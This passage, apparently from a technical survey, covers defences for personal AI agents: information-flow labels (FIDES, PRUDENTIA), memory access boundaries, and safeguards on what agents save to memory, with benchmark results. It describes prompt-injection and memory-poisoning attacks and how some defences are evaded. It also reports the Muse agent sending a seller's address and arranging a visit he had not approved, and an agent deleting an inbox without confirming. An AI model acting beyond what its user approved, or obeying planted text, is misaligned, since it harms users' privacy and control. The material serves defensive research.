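CaMeL's plan can only choose among steps that it already contains, so CaMeL can't handle an open-ended request such as "do whatever the clinic's letter asks". FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns text with a stricter label than the planner's prompt, FIDES stores the text and gives the planner a placeholder, such as `#letter#`. The planner has three options:

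- It can pass the placeholder to another tool.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the text.
- It can open the text, after which everything it writes carries the letter's label.

FIDES can also restrict a quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. An attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes or no, so a developer may let the planner act on such an answer even though it came from untrusted text. A date could work in a similar way. A choice among the next 365 days carries less than nine bits of information, which is enough for a wrong date but not for a sentence about someone's heart. Costa and colleagues didn't test restricted answers because few of the tasks needed them.

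They tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks in *AgentDojo* (2024). One of its attacks tries to make an agent send the user's Facebook security code to the attacker. With GPT-4o, the results were:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks done | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
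| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. With placeholders alone, 21 attacks still succeeded, so the checks provided the security. The placeholders allowed some tasks to be completed that the checks would otherwise have blocked. The exception was travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o handled the placeholders badly. With o1, a more capable model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

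The counts of zero successful attacks look lower than they would be for a real mailbox. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attacker could hide an instruction. Nobody has a list of all such places in real mail. They also did not count attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, though a changed word or number in a medication list could itself cause harm.

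### Planning to interrupt the user less

The FIDES planner isn't given the rules its actions must satisfy, so it may open a text unnecessarily and then have its next action blocked. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES to avoid this. The PRUDENTIA planner is given the labels and each tool's policy. Before opening a text, it has to explain why it needs to and what it will do next. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a text, which is called *endorsement*, instead of requesting approval for each action that follows. Endorsing an email that contains a ten-item to-do list takes one prompt instead of ten.

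With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, this greatly reduced the number of prompts:

| Agent | Tasks done without any prompt | Tasks done with unlimited prompts | Prompts in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 35% | 72% | 52 |
| FIDES | 57% | 79% | 41 |
| PRUDENTIA | 73% | 80% | 7 |

The older GPT-4o had trouble with the extra planning. With that model, PRUDENTIA completed slightly more tasks overall than FIDES but needed 24 prompts, compared with eight for FIDES. PRUDENTIA also cost more, averaging 3.9 cents per office task against 1.7 cents for FIDES.

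Kolluri and colleagues also tested attacks on agents in WASP, a second collection of tasks that uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which never had to ask the user anything. But the tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the planner never needed to open text written by an outsider. A task that required opening such text, such as following a clinic's instructions, would be a harder test.

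Kolluri and colleagues report no successful attacks on PRUDENTIA in AgentDojo, but they assumed, rather than tested, that a user would review and stop any harmful action that reached them. That assumption is hard to accept because most of the professional testers approved a dangerous command, though seven prompts are easier to take seriously than 52. Endorsement also makes a careless answer riskier, because a user who vouches for a forged letter from the clinic makes all of its contents trusted.

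### What labels cost

Each private document an agent reads can reduce the number of people it may write to. Suppose the assistant opens a letter from the clinic, a statement from the bank and a message from the user's sister, each labelled as readable only by the user and its sender. Only the user may read all three, so the assistant can no longer send anything it writes to anyone else. A developer can limit this by starting each email with a fresh prompt. Costa and colleagues describe another approach, which they did not use, that identifies the messages that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone, so that it needs only their labels. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that, when a rule blocks a call, uses workflow steps and approval powers registered by developers to find a permitted way forward. Any resulting permission covers only that call.

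Someone also has to assign the labels. For mail, Costa and colleagues infer the permitted readers from the sender and recipients, although the recipients may have shared the message more widely. A medication list has no sender or recipients, so the developer has to choose a default. If the default is "anyone", the check approves every disclosure of the list. If it is "only the user", the assistant has to ask before telling a pharmacist about bisoprolol, which seems an acceptable interruption. Saved memories need labels too, because a note that the user has a heart condition is as sensitive as the letter it came from.

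Sometimes it is right to relax a label, which is called *declassification*. For example, the manager needs the new date, which came from the clinic's letter. A developer could write a rule that releases the date of an appointment, in a fixed format, to the user's manager, but few cases are this simple. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let PRUDENTIA declassify data because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Instead, PRUDENTIA asks the user to approve the particular call.

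Labels also don't cover what people can infer from an agent's behaviour. If the assistant emails the manager only when a test result is bad, the arrival of the email reveals the result, even if the text doesn't mention it. According to Costa and colleagues, closing this gap would essentially mean forbidding any action that outsiders can observe after the agent has read something secret. They accept the gap to keep the system usable.

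### The Muse address case

In September 2026, Meta's new personal agent, Muse, gave a man's home address to a stranger and arranged for the stranger to come to his building without his knowledge (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*). According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's original report, the man was Matt Robb, a technology reviewer who was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer named Usman and sent him Robb's address in Toronto. When Usman arrived with his wife and daughter, he received the reply "yep I'm here!", but Robb was out, and Usman left after 20 minutes.

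Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but says he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. He says that a standing setting for Marketplace messages let Muse arrange the visit, and that he had expected to approve it first (EconoTimes, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, 2026).

Data minimisation would probably not have prevented this, since a buyer who collects a keyboard needs an address. Separating the plan from untrusted text would probably not have helped either, because nothing in these accounts suggests that Usman tricked the agent. Under contextual integrity, the data and the recipient may both have been right, but the agent should have shared the address only after the seller agreed to the visit. A label that made the address readable only by Robb would have enforced this, because the runtime would have blocked the message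 and asked Robb whether Usman could have the address. If the label had instead listed every interested buyer as a permitted reader, the address would have gone out anyway. In either case, a secrecy check would have let through the false claim that Robb was at home, because it contained nothing secret.

Muse already had a check on outgoing data, a tool called Sentinel. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel monitors everything leaving the user's virtual machine (the isolated computer on which the agent runs) and looks for a policy that authorises it. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta as saying, "Nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it." According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta designed Muse to require approval for more sensitive actions and to carry out lower-risk ones the user had already authorised.

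It is not publicly known whether Sentinel recognised the home address in the message, or which policy it applied. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authority it already had. Meta says Muse usually asks for permission (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), quotes Meta's David Singleton as saying the company had looked into similar complaints and repeatedly found that Muse was following users' direct instructions. If Muse was also following direct instructions here, Sentinel may have worked as designed and matched the message to a permission that Robb did not realise covered his address.

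## Limiting which memories an agent can read

An agent can't repeat a memory that never reached its model. The labels described above follow private data after a model has read it, whereas a memory boundary decides what the model can read in the first place. Suppose the clinic offers several times on Thursday 18 March, and the assistant has to choose one and write back to the receptionist. Its long-term memory includes these entries:

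- The user prefers mornings.
- The user has atrial fibrillation.
- The user sees a therapist at 9:00 on Thursdays.
- The user is allergic to peanuts.
- The user's sister is getting divorced.

An assistant booking an appointment can use the user's preference for mornings and their therapy session to choose a time. It doesn't need to know about their sister's divorce, and it should not mention the therapy session in its message to the receptionist.

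### How a memory reaches the model

Many systems find relevant memories with an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a memory system of this kind from Microsoft. Given the request to choose a time, it would work like this:

1. A language model decides that the request calls for saved memories.
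2. The embedding model turns the request into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. The search index compares this list with those of the memories that the user may read, and returns the closest matches.
4. Ordinary code drops matches whose content or keywords are not close enough to the request.
5. A language model scores each remaining memory from 0 to 1 for relevance.
6. The system averages that score with one for recency, which runs from 0 for the oldest remaining memory to 1 for the newest. The memories with the highest averages go into the model's prompt.

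The averaging in step 6 can rank a barely relevant new memory above a highly relevant old one. If "the user prefers mornings" is the oldest match and has a relevance of 0.9, its average is 0.45. A memory saved yesterday with a relevance of 0.3 gets 0.65. When Johnson and colleagues had a language model judge the relevance of the retrieved memories in their tests, the average was 45% at best. They think the system probably fetches too many weak matches because it always fetches the same number.

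Other assistants don't search the memories first. Extracted system prompts suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of the user's memories at the start of each conversation, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). With that design, the sister's divorce could be in the prompt while the assistant writes to the receptionist.

### Why the access filter has to run first

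In step 3, the index searches only the memories that this user may read. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, argues against letting the model read every memory and then removing forbidden details from its answer, because redaction comes too late to undo the model's exposure to them. Suppose relatives are planning a dinner in a group chat with the assistant. If the model has read about the divorce, it may suggest seating the sister and her husband at different tables. The suggestion doesn't mention the divorce, so a filter would find nothing to remove.

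Liu's solution is for agents that talk to several people. Each memory keeps a record of its *audience*, the people present when the agent recorded it. Before the runtime builds a prompt, ordinary code compares that audience with the people who can see the current conversation:

```
admit memory m only if   viewers ⊆ audience(m)

if the viewers are uncertain:   viewers = everyone
```

Suppose the user mentioned the diagnosis in a chat with their sister, so its audience is the user and the sister.

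| Current conversation | Viewers | Does the diagnosis enter the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat with the assistant | User | Yes |
| Chat with the sister | User, sister | Yes |
| Family group | User, sister, cousin | No |
| Group with an inconsistent member list | Treated as everyone | No |

The reader lists in FIDES work on a similar principle but take effect only after the model has opened a private text. Under Liu's rule, the model can read a memory only if everyone in the conversation is entitled to know it.

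Liu tested the rule in 79 synthetic scenarios. No forbidden memory entered a prompt, and the permitted ones remained available in every scenario. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the design, since code, not the model, makes the decision. The test therefore mainly shows that the software applies the rule correctly.

It is harder to find every route a memory can take into a prompt. Liu checked three stores: recent messages, long-term summaries, and a graph of facts about people and things. The graph also contained summaries that could combine facts from several conversations without recording where each fact came from. The system can't check those facts individually, so it withholds the summaries from everyone except the owner.

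The rule blocks some harmless uses. Even if the sister and the cousin each learned of the diagnosis in separate chats, the assistant can't mention it when both are present. Liu accepts this because the alternative, having the system infer what people already know, could cause leaks.

The rule has a more serious limitation for a personal assistant, which does most of its work with only the user present. The rule then admits every memory, even if the assistant's next step is to write to the receptionist. Liu leaves the agent's actions out of scope. A developer could split the task into two prompts. The first would contain the user's memories and produce only a time. The second would contain that time, without the memories, and produce the message. The therapy session could then influence the chosen time without appearing in the message.

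### Where to draw the boundary

A boundary can follow the account, the project, the person the memory is about, the agent or the session.

| Boundary | What the agent can read | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything saved under one login | A couple who share a login also share their memories |
| Project | Memories saved in the same workspace | An allergy saved elsewhere is missing when it matters |
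| Subject | Memories about one person | "Mum and I both take bisoprolol" is about two people |
| Agent | Memories saved by the same agent | One agent can ask another for what it can't read itself |
| Session | Only the current conversation | The user has to repeat everything next time |

Almost every product needs the account boundary, and the other boundaries can narrow access further. Developers may overlook the subject boundary because the user is entitled to see the information it covers. For example, if the user also manages their mother's medicines, the assistant could retrieve her dose of bisoprolol and save it to the user's own list. In its help page *Health in ChatGPT*, OpenAI advises people who want to explore someone else's health information to use a separate account, or a separate project with its own memory.

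The account boundary is also too coarse for conversations with other people. Liu points out that a tag with one person's name doesn't show whether that person said something in private or in a group.

### One shared store or several separate ones

Developers can enforce an account boundary in two ways. With *logical separation*, one database holds everybody's memories and each entry has its owner's ID. Liu gives the example of Mem0, a memory system for AI agents, which tags memories by user and filters each search by that tag. Developers can instead give each user a separate store.

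If a programmer adds a feature to a system with a shared database and forgets the filter, the search looks through everyone's memories and returns the closest match. A question about bisoprolol might return another patient's dose, which would look plausible enough to go unnoticed. With separate stores, the code has to open a particular store before it can search, so if the programmer forgets to specify one, the search fails and the user sees an error. If the code opens the wrong store, however, the agent can read all of another person's memories. Separate stores also give the developer more databases to maintain.

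Johnson and colleagues chose a single index to avoid running a separate store for each user. A developer who does the same can put the filter inside the only function that can search the database, which makes it hard to forget. Like the permission check, the function should take the user's identity from the signed-in session. One of Liu's lookup functions has such a check built in and returns "not found" whether a memory is missing or forbidden, so the response doesn't reveal that a forbidden memory exists.

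Neither design controls what an agent passes on after a permitted search. In simulations from *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a malicious tool obtained up to 80% of saved records despite strict separation between users.

### Memories that several people share

If a couple share an assistant, both may need to know when the clinic closes, but one may not want the other to read notes from therapy. In AIM, a language model labels each new memory as private or public. The index then lets everyone retrieve public memories but only the owner retrieve private ones.

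The filter is deterministic, but it depends on a label that a model chose. Johnson and colleagues tested five models on 672 simulated interactions involving 93 users, and the best model chose the correct label 96.0% of the time. That figure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. If the model labels the clinic's opening hours as private, the partner only has to look them up, but if it labels the therapy notes as public, the filter will show them to anyone whose search matches.

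Public memories can also spread errors. Johnson and colleagues describe a rule that only a memory's creator may change or delete it, but they list as a limitation that any user can add or edit public memories. Even if the rule works, one person can add a wrong clinic address that everyone's assistant then reads.

AIM has no level between one user and all users, though Johnson and colleagues suggest adding one. In Liu's system, a memory can already belong to exactly two people. Code sets this audience from the list of participants, so no model has to judge what is private. But the system never widens an audience, so the user can't share a private note with their partner by changing its label and would have to tell the assistant again with the partner present.

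### Claude's projects

Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, apart from other projects and from chats outside projects, according to Anthropic's August 2026 help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. When Claude searches past chats from within a project, it searches only that project. A user could therefore create a project for the heart clinic and keep what Claude learns there out of a project for work.

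Claude doesn't save health information unless the user turns on memory for sensitive topics. Claude's chat and its Cowork agent share one memory when Cowork runs in the cloud. Cowork sessions that run on the user's computer don't use memory.

### ChatGPT's changing rule for health memories

OpenAI's statements about health memories seem to contradict each other because the company changed the product during 2026. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced a separate space for health with its own memories in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. In a health chat, ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats, such as a recent house move, but health information and memories would "never flow back" into other chats. An early help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, still gave this rule in June.

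On 23 July, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT's health feature to users in the United States and announced it in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that the new version is part of the main ChatGPT product instead of a separate workspace. If a user has memory turned on, conversations that use connected health accounts can create memories to personalise future chats, according to OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November.

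OpenAI thus replaced a one-way barrier with memory that ordinary chats can share. It made the change between June and 19 November, probably with the July release. At the end of November, these rules applied:

| Health information | Can ChatGPT use it in other chats? |
|---|---|
| Something the user says in a conversation that uses Health | Yes, if memory is on and ChatGPT saves it |
| Synced records, such as laboratory results | Yes, when relevant and when the user's settings allow it |
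| Memories from the earlier version, now in a "Health Project" | No |
| Memories in a new project with "project-only memory" turned on | No |

ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from synced records, but it may save a memory from a conversation that uses Health, such as one in which the user discusses a synced test result. Turning memory off prevents this but doesn't stop ChatGPT from consulting the records in an unrelated chat. A separate Health permission controls that, and by default it allows actions that OpenAI considers low-risk.

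Someone who started using the new version because of the January announcement could easily miss that they now have to set up the separation themselves, which was originally automatic. OpenAI also changed its rule on training. In January, it said it would not train its foundation models on Health conversations. It still excludes synced records, but may now train on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings.

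### Permitted to read, wrong to use

An access filter lets a user's assistant read about the user's therapy session. If the assistant then tells a receptionist about the session, it has used the memory inappropriately, even though it was authorised to read it.

CIMemories, a test that Mireshghallah and colleagues published in 2025, measures this kind of mistake by applying contextual integrity to saved memories. As *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes it, the test gives a model memories containing detailed profiles of invented users, then tasks such as applying for a bank loan or emailing a landlord. Each pair of a personal detail and a task has a label showing whether sharing the detail would be inappropriate, as with medical history in a loan application. The highest violation rate for any model was 69%. *Privacy Collapse* adds that training a model to be more helpful can make it share more,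 such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

PersistBench tests how memories affect a model's answers to the user. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 cases, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories, all of which went into the prompt. In 200 cases, the risk was *cross-domain leakage*, in which a memory from one part of life distorts an answer about another. Another 200 tested *sycophancy*, in which the model agrees with a belief in the user's memories instead of answering objectively. In the remaining 100, a good answer needed the memories. These are the results for five of the 18 models:

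| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 91% | 100% | 12% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These rates don't measure how often memories spoil everyday answers, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find cases that made models fail, then had people check that the cases were realistic. They gave each model three attempts at every leakage and sycophancy case and counted the case as a failure if any attempt failed. If attempts were independent, a model with a 22% chance of failing each one would have a reported failure rate of about 53%. The models are about a year old, and none was using tools.

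GPT-4o leaked little but also ignored more than half of the helpful memories, so its low leakage may partly reflect a tendency to ignore memories in general. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and almost always used the helpful ones, so a model can limit leakage and still use helpful memories. A developer who tests only for leakage might choose a model that ignores helpful memories, such as the user's allergy.

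### Sorting memories and leaving some out

One simple remedy is to organise the memories in the prompt. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, had a language model group them under headings such as "Health" and "Schedule". In tests on PersistBench with seven models, their best version, in which the model could add its own headings, reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points. Models also failed to use helpful memories slightly less often (20.7% of cases, down from 23.3%), but sycophancy hardly changed.

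Headings add little overhead, but they don't limit what the agent can read, since every memory is still in the prompt. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026; a different Liu) tested methods that leave some memories out. After the search, a language model reads the request and all the retrieved memories together. It labels each memory, for example as a fact or a belief, and as about the user or someone else. Ordinary code then uses these labels to decide what enters the prompt.

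Liu and Ding compared two versions. One judges each memory as a whole. The other splits it first, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" becomes a preference and a factual claim, and the code can admit the preference alone. They used four tasks with 300 questions each, and compared both versions with a system that put every retrieved memory into the prompt:

| Measure | All retrieved memories | Whole memories judged | Split memories judged |
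|---|---|---|---|
| Failures across all tasks | 46.2% | 39.5% | 37.4% |
| A saved preference distorts a factual answer | 45.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| A saved claim overrides the evidence provided | 91.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| The model fails to apply a useful preference | 14.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |

Overall failures fell by 6.7 points when the system judged whole memories and by 8.8 points when it split them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The split version missed Liu and Ding's target of a 10-point improvement.

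The third row of the table shows a risk in the cardiology task. Suppose a saved memory gives the bisoprolol dose as 2.5 mg and the clinic's new letter gives 5 mg. In conflicts like this, the model usually followed the memory, even with the new methods. When Liu and Ding removed all memories, the misleading answers disappeared. An assistant copying a new dose from a letter doesn't need a memory of the old one, so the runtime should leave it out.

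Liu and Ding also tested whether it is enough to tell a model not to rely on a memory. Each memory had a score for its influence on the answer. The model failed in 42.5% of leakage cases when the prompt contained all the memories and instructions on how to treat them. Failures fell to 25.0% when Liu and Ding kept the instructions but removed the memories with low influence scores. A developer who knows that a memory is irrelevant should therefore remove it and not just add a warning.

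### When a boundary hides something useful

Knowing which memories are irrelevant is hard. Both PersistBench studies tried admitting only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried having a language model choose which memories to admit.

| Filter | Leakage | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.5 (Hannoon and colleagues) | 56.2% → 24.4% | 23.3% → 71.3% |
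| Similarity of at least 0.6 (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 0% | 20% → 97% |
| Language model chooses (Pulipaka and colleagues) | 50% → 31% | 19% → 27% |

The strictest filter stopped leakage by making memory almost useless. Using a language model to choose which memories the agent could read gave a better balance between preventing leakage and keeping memory useful, but nearly a third of the leakage cases still failed.

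A strict partition has the same problem. If the user asks the assistant to book a restaurant near the clinic for lunch after the appointment, a system that reserves health memories for health tasks would leave out the peanut allergy. OpenAI uses a similar example, finding a restaurant that accommodates an allergy, to explain why ChatGPT may consult health records in other chats. Under the January rule, an ordinary chat could not have used an allergy saved in the health space, so the user would have had to mention it again.

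Johnson and colleagues designed AIM's relevance scores on the assumption that an irrelevant memory does more harm than a missing one of marginal relevance. That is reasonable for a taste in music, but a missing allergy could put the user in hospital. When Liu and Ding's whole-memory version is uncertain about a memory, it keeps constraints and current preferences but leaves out beliefs and unverified facts. An access check should still fail closed, because uncertainty there concerns whether the person may see the memory.

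A developer can also keep the health partition but make individual facts available outside it. The assistant could ask the user once whether to save "no peanuts" as a general dietary requirement. Later restaurant searches could use that entry without opening the health memories, so the restaurant would learn about the peanuts but not the atrial fibrillation.

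## Deciding what may be saved to memory

A memory boundary limits which saved memories an agent can read, but a memory inside the boundary can still be wrong. For example, the cardiology assistant has a saved memory that the user prefers mornings. The user may have said so, but the assistant could have saved the same words after reading in the clinic's newsletter that patients prefer morning appointments and mistaking this for a fact about the user. It would then pick the earliest time on 18 March, and do the same for later appointments, even though the user never expressed that preference.

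Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that someone who plants a memory has to succeed only once, because saved memories carry over into later conversations. Companies have tried this for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some "Summarize with AI" buttons contain hidden instructions to remember a company as a trusted source. It found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies, but that figure counts attempts, not memories that an assistant saved.

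### How a memory goes wrong

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The user says "Mum prefers mornings", and the assistant saves it as the user's preference | Showing the user the new entry |
| Outdated fact | The assistant still remembers 2.5 mg of bisoprolol after the dose has risen to 5 mg | An expiry date, and a look at the current medication list |
| Inference saved as a statement | The user books two morning appointments, and the assistant saves "prefers mornings" | Saving only what happened: "booked two morning appointments" |
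| Planted text | An outsider writes an email designed to make the assistant save a certain pharmacy as one the user trusts | Recording who wrote the text |

The clinic meant no harm with its newsletter, but the agent still saved an outsider's words as the user's wish, as it can with text planted deliberately. Recording the source of each memory would expose both errors.

Memory software can introduce errors by rewriting tentative remarks as facts. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, with passing remarks that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted to administrator. Both products recorded the remark as a confident fact every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Kwon also tried four conversations in which Alice had been promoted but had since lost the role. Both products updated the memory if the conversation included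 the correction, but otherwise kept the promotion as a current fact. An agent that controlled access then granted about 70% of Alice's requests, including all that exceeded her real rights.

Warnings did not solve the problem. An "unverified" label changed some models' decisions and had no effect on others. An instruction to distrust the memory made every model refer every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. Adding a staff directory as a second source worked much better, and all three models that Kwon tested this way made every decision correctly. Kwon designed the directory to be reliable, but the lesson applies to the cardiology task, where the assistant should take a dose from the medication list and not from its memory of the list.

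### A procedure for saving

According to Dash and colleagues, agents write to long-term memory in four ways. They follow an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant, summarise a conversation that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Whatever the model selects usually goes straight into storage. In tests on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, attempts to plant memories succeeded about half the time. Defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection, because a planted memory doesn't have to contain an instruction.

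A save procedure puts checks between the model's decision and the store. For the newsletter, it could work like this:

1. Extract the candidate. The model proposes one claim, "the user prefers mornings", and quotes the words it relied on.
2. Attach the source. Ordinary code finds the quoted words in the newsletter and records the sender and date.
3. Classify the claim's sensitivity. A preference for mornings is ordinary, but a heart condition is not.
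4. Compare the claim with existing entries. The user may already have asked for afternoons.
5. Decide whether to save it. The runtime refuses, because a claim about what the user wants needs the user's own words.
6. Notify the user of any new entry and offer a way to correct it.
7. Set an expiry. "Can't travel until April" should lapse in April, while an allergy should stay until the user removes it.

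The decision in step 5 could follow these rules:

```
if the source is unknown:                            refuse
if the product never stores this type of data:       refuse
if it is sensitive and the user hasn't opted in:     refuse
if it states what the user wants or allows,
   and the source isn't the user:                    refuse
if it contradicts something the user said before:    ask user
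otherwise:                                           save
```

If the user later says that mornings suit them, the assistant can save the preference with that message as its source. Code can confirm that the user wrote the quoted words, but a model still has to judge whether those words support the claim, so a misunderstanding can still be saved. The notice gives the user a chance to catch it.

Refusing to save something can be unsafe. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) warns that an agent that forgets a permission was withdrawn will keep acting on it. The paper also describes what is apparently the inbox deletion that Yan recounts, and says it happened because the agent's software lost the owner's instruction to confirm first when it condensed the conversation. If the enforcement layer holds a restriction, a bad summary can't erase it.

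### Authority laundering

*Authority laundering* happens when a memory gains authority that its source never had. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something directly, while in the other, the same claim comes from a source that can't speak for the user, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion.

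Zhan and colleagues tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorised claims were saved as the user's preferences or decisions, facts about the user, or standing rules. The remaining combination avoided the error only by saving none of the claims. The models left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, saved 8.2% with their limits intact and saved 17.8% with too much authority. About two-thirds of the claims they saved therefore had too much authority.

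The same thing can happen within a single conversation. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) mentions a report from a user of the coding agent Codex, in which a summary presented the assistant's own plan as authorised by the user.

Zhan and colleagues then gave models a memory whose source did not permit an action, and a task that invited that action. When the memory did not record its source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced this only to 40.5%, but adding a separate, correct label for what the memory could authorise reduced it to 5.8%. In a complete system, a model identified the message each memory came from, and code assigned the label based on who wrote it. Forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to none in 350 cases, and the success rate on permitted tasks stayed at about 40%.

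A model could still ignore those labels. Even with correct labels, GPT-5.4 mini took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases.

### SAFE-Mem: authority for each claim

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, describe a system in which ordinary code keeps a memory out of the prompt if its source can't support the intended use. SAFE-Mem divides what the agent reads into single claims and gives each one three labels. The *kind* is what the claim would do if the agent adopted it, the *authority* is the strongest kind that its source can establish, and the *scope* is the person for whom that authority holds. There are five kinds, from weakest to strongest:

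| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | "The newsletter reports that patients prefer mornings" |
| Attribute | "The user is allergic to peanuts" |
| Preference | "The user prefers mornings" |
| Rule | "Never book anything on a Friday" |
| Permission | "The assistant may accept the clinic's invitations" |

The user's own messages can establish any kind, but only for that user. Text from an email, document or web page can establish only a description, even if it claims to come from the user. SAFE-Mem then applies two rules:

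```
level(claim) = the weaker of its kind and its authority

admit the claim only if   level(claim) ≥ level the request needs
                  and     its scope covers the person concerned
                          (not required for descriptions)
```

Suppose the model extracts "the user prefers mornings" from the newsletter. The claim's kind is preference, but its authority is only description, so its level is description. The code can add the claim to the prompt when the user asks what the newsletter said, but withholds it when the assistant has to choose a time for the user, because that choice requires a claim at the preference level.

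Claims should be labelled individually when one message mixes sources. A user might write, "Remember that I can't do Fridays. Also, summarise this newsletter," and paste in the text. A content filter finds nothing suspicious and may save the newsletter's claims as the user's own. A rule that rejects the whole entry because part of it came from outside also discards the user's note about Fridays. SAFE-Mem extracts the request to remember from the user's sentences alone and treats the newsletter separately. If outside text was in the prompt when the model extracted a claim, the claim gets the authority level of the least trusted source in that prompt, unless the user explicitly asked to keep it.

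Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, the collection of attacks that Dash and colleagues built. Of the cases they scored, 2,999 were attacks, 249 were requests to remember something, and 2,607 contained outside text that merely suggested something about the user, much like the newsletter. These are the results with GPT-5.6-terra:

| System | Basis for decisions | Successful attacks | Requests to remember fulfilled | Suggestions not repeated as facts about the user |
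|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 26.7% | 75.9% | 35.1% |
| LLM sanitizer | Content | 24.2% | 74.3% | 35.1% |
| A-MemGuard | Content | 13.1% | 70.3% | 42.1% |
| TMA-NM | Source of the whole entry | 2.7% | 9.6% | 94.7% |
| SAFE-Mem | Source of each claim | 2.6% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The content filters failed to stop many attacks. A-MemGuard checks whether memories agree, so an attacker can defeat it by repeating a claim in different words. With GPT-4o-mini and five reworded copies, 68.1% of attacks succeeded against A-MemGuard and 7.5% against SAFE-Mem. TMA-NM's whole-entry rule stopped attacks about as well as SAFE-Mem, and slightly better on the other three models. But it lost most of what users had asked the agent to remember, because those requests usually arrived with outside text.

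The last column shows that, with SAFE-Mem, the agent still repeated an outsider's suggestion as a fact about the user in about half of the harmless cases. A personal assistant can avoid some of this risk by not saving the newsletter's claim, since the newsletter is still in the mailbox if the user asks about it.

SAFE-Mem filters out planted claims when memory is searched, rather than keeping them out of storage. With GPT-5.6-terra, it stored them in 38.0% of attack cases, but they reached the prompt in only 1.1%. Its protection therefore depends on every search going through the filter. When Li and colleagues added a warning label to forbidden claims instead of blocking them, the rate of successful attacks rose from 2.6% to 6.2%, and with GPT-4o-mini from 6.2% to 19.6%.

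SAFE-Mem was also tested on a shared memory of patient records. One user had planted material in it that led the agent to look up the wrong patient. The agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, wrote code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but SAFE-Mem's check on tool calls stopped all of that code from running. Without the scope rule, 44.4% of the attacks went through.

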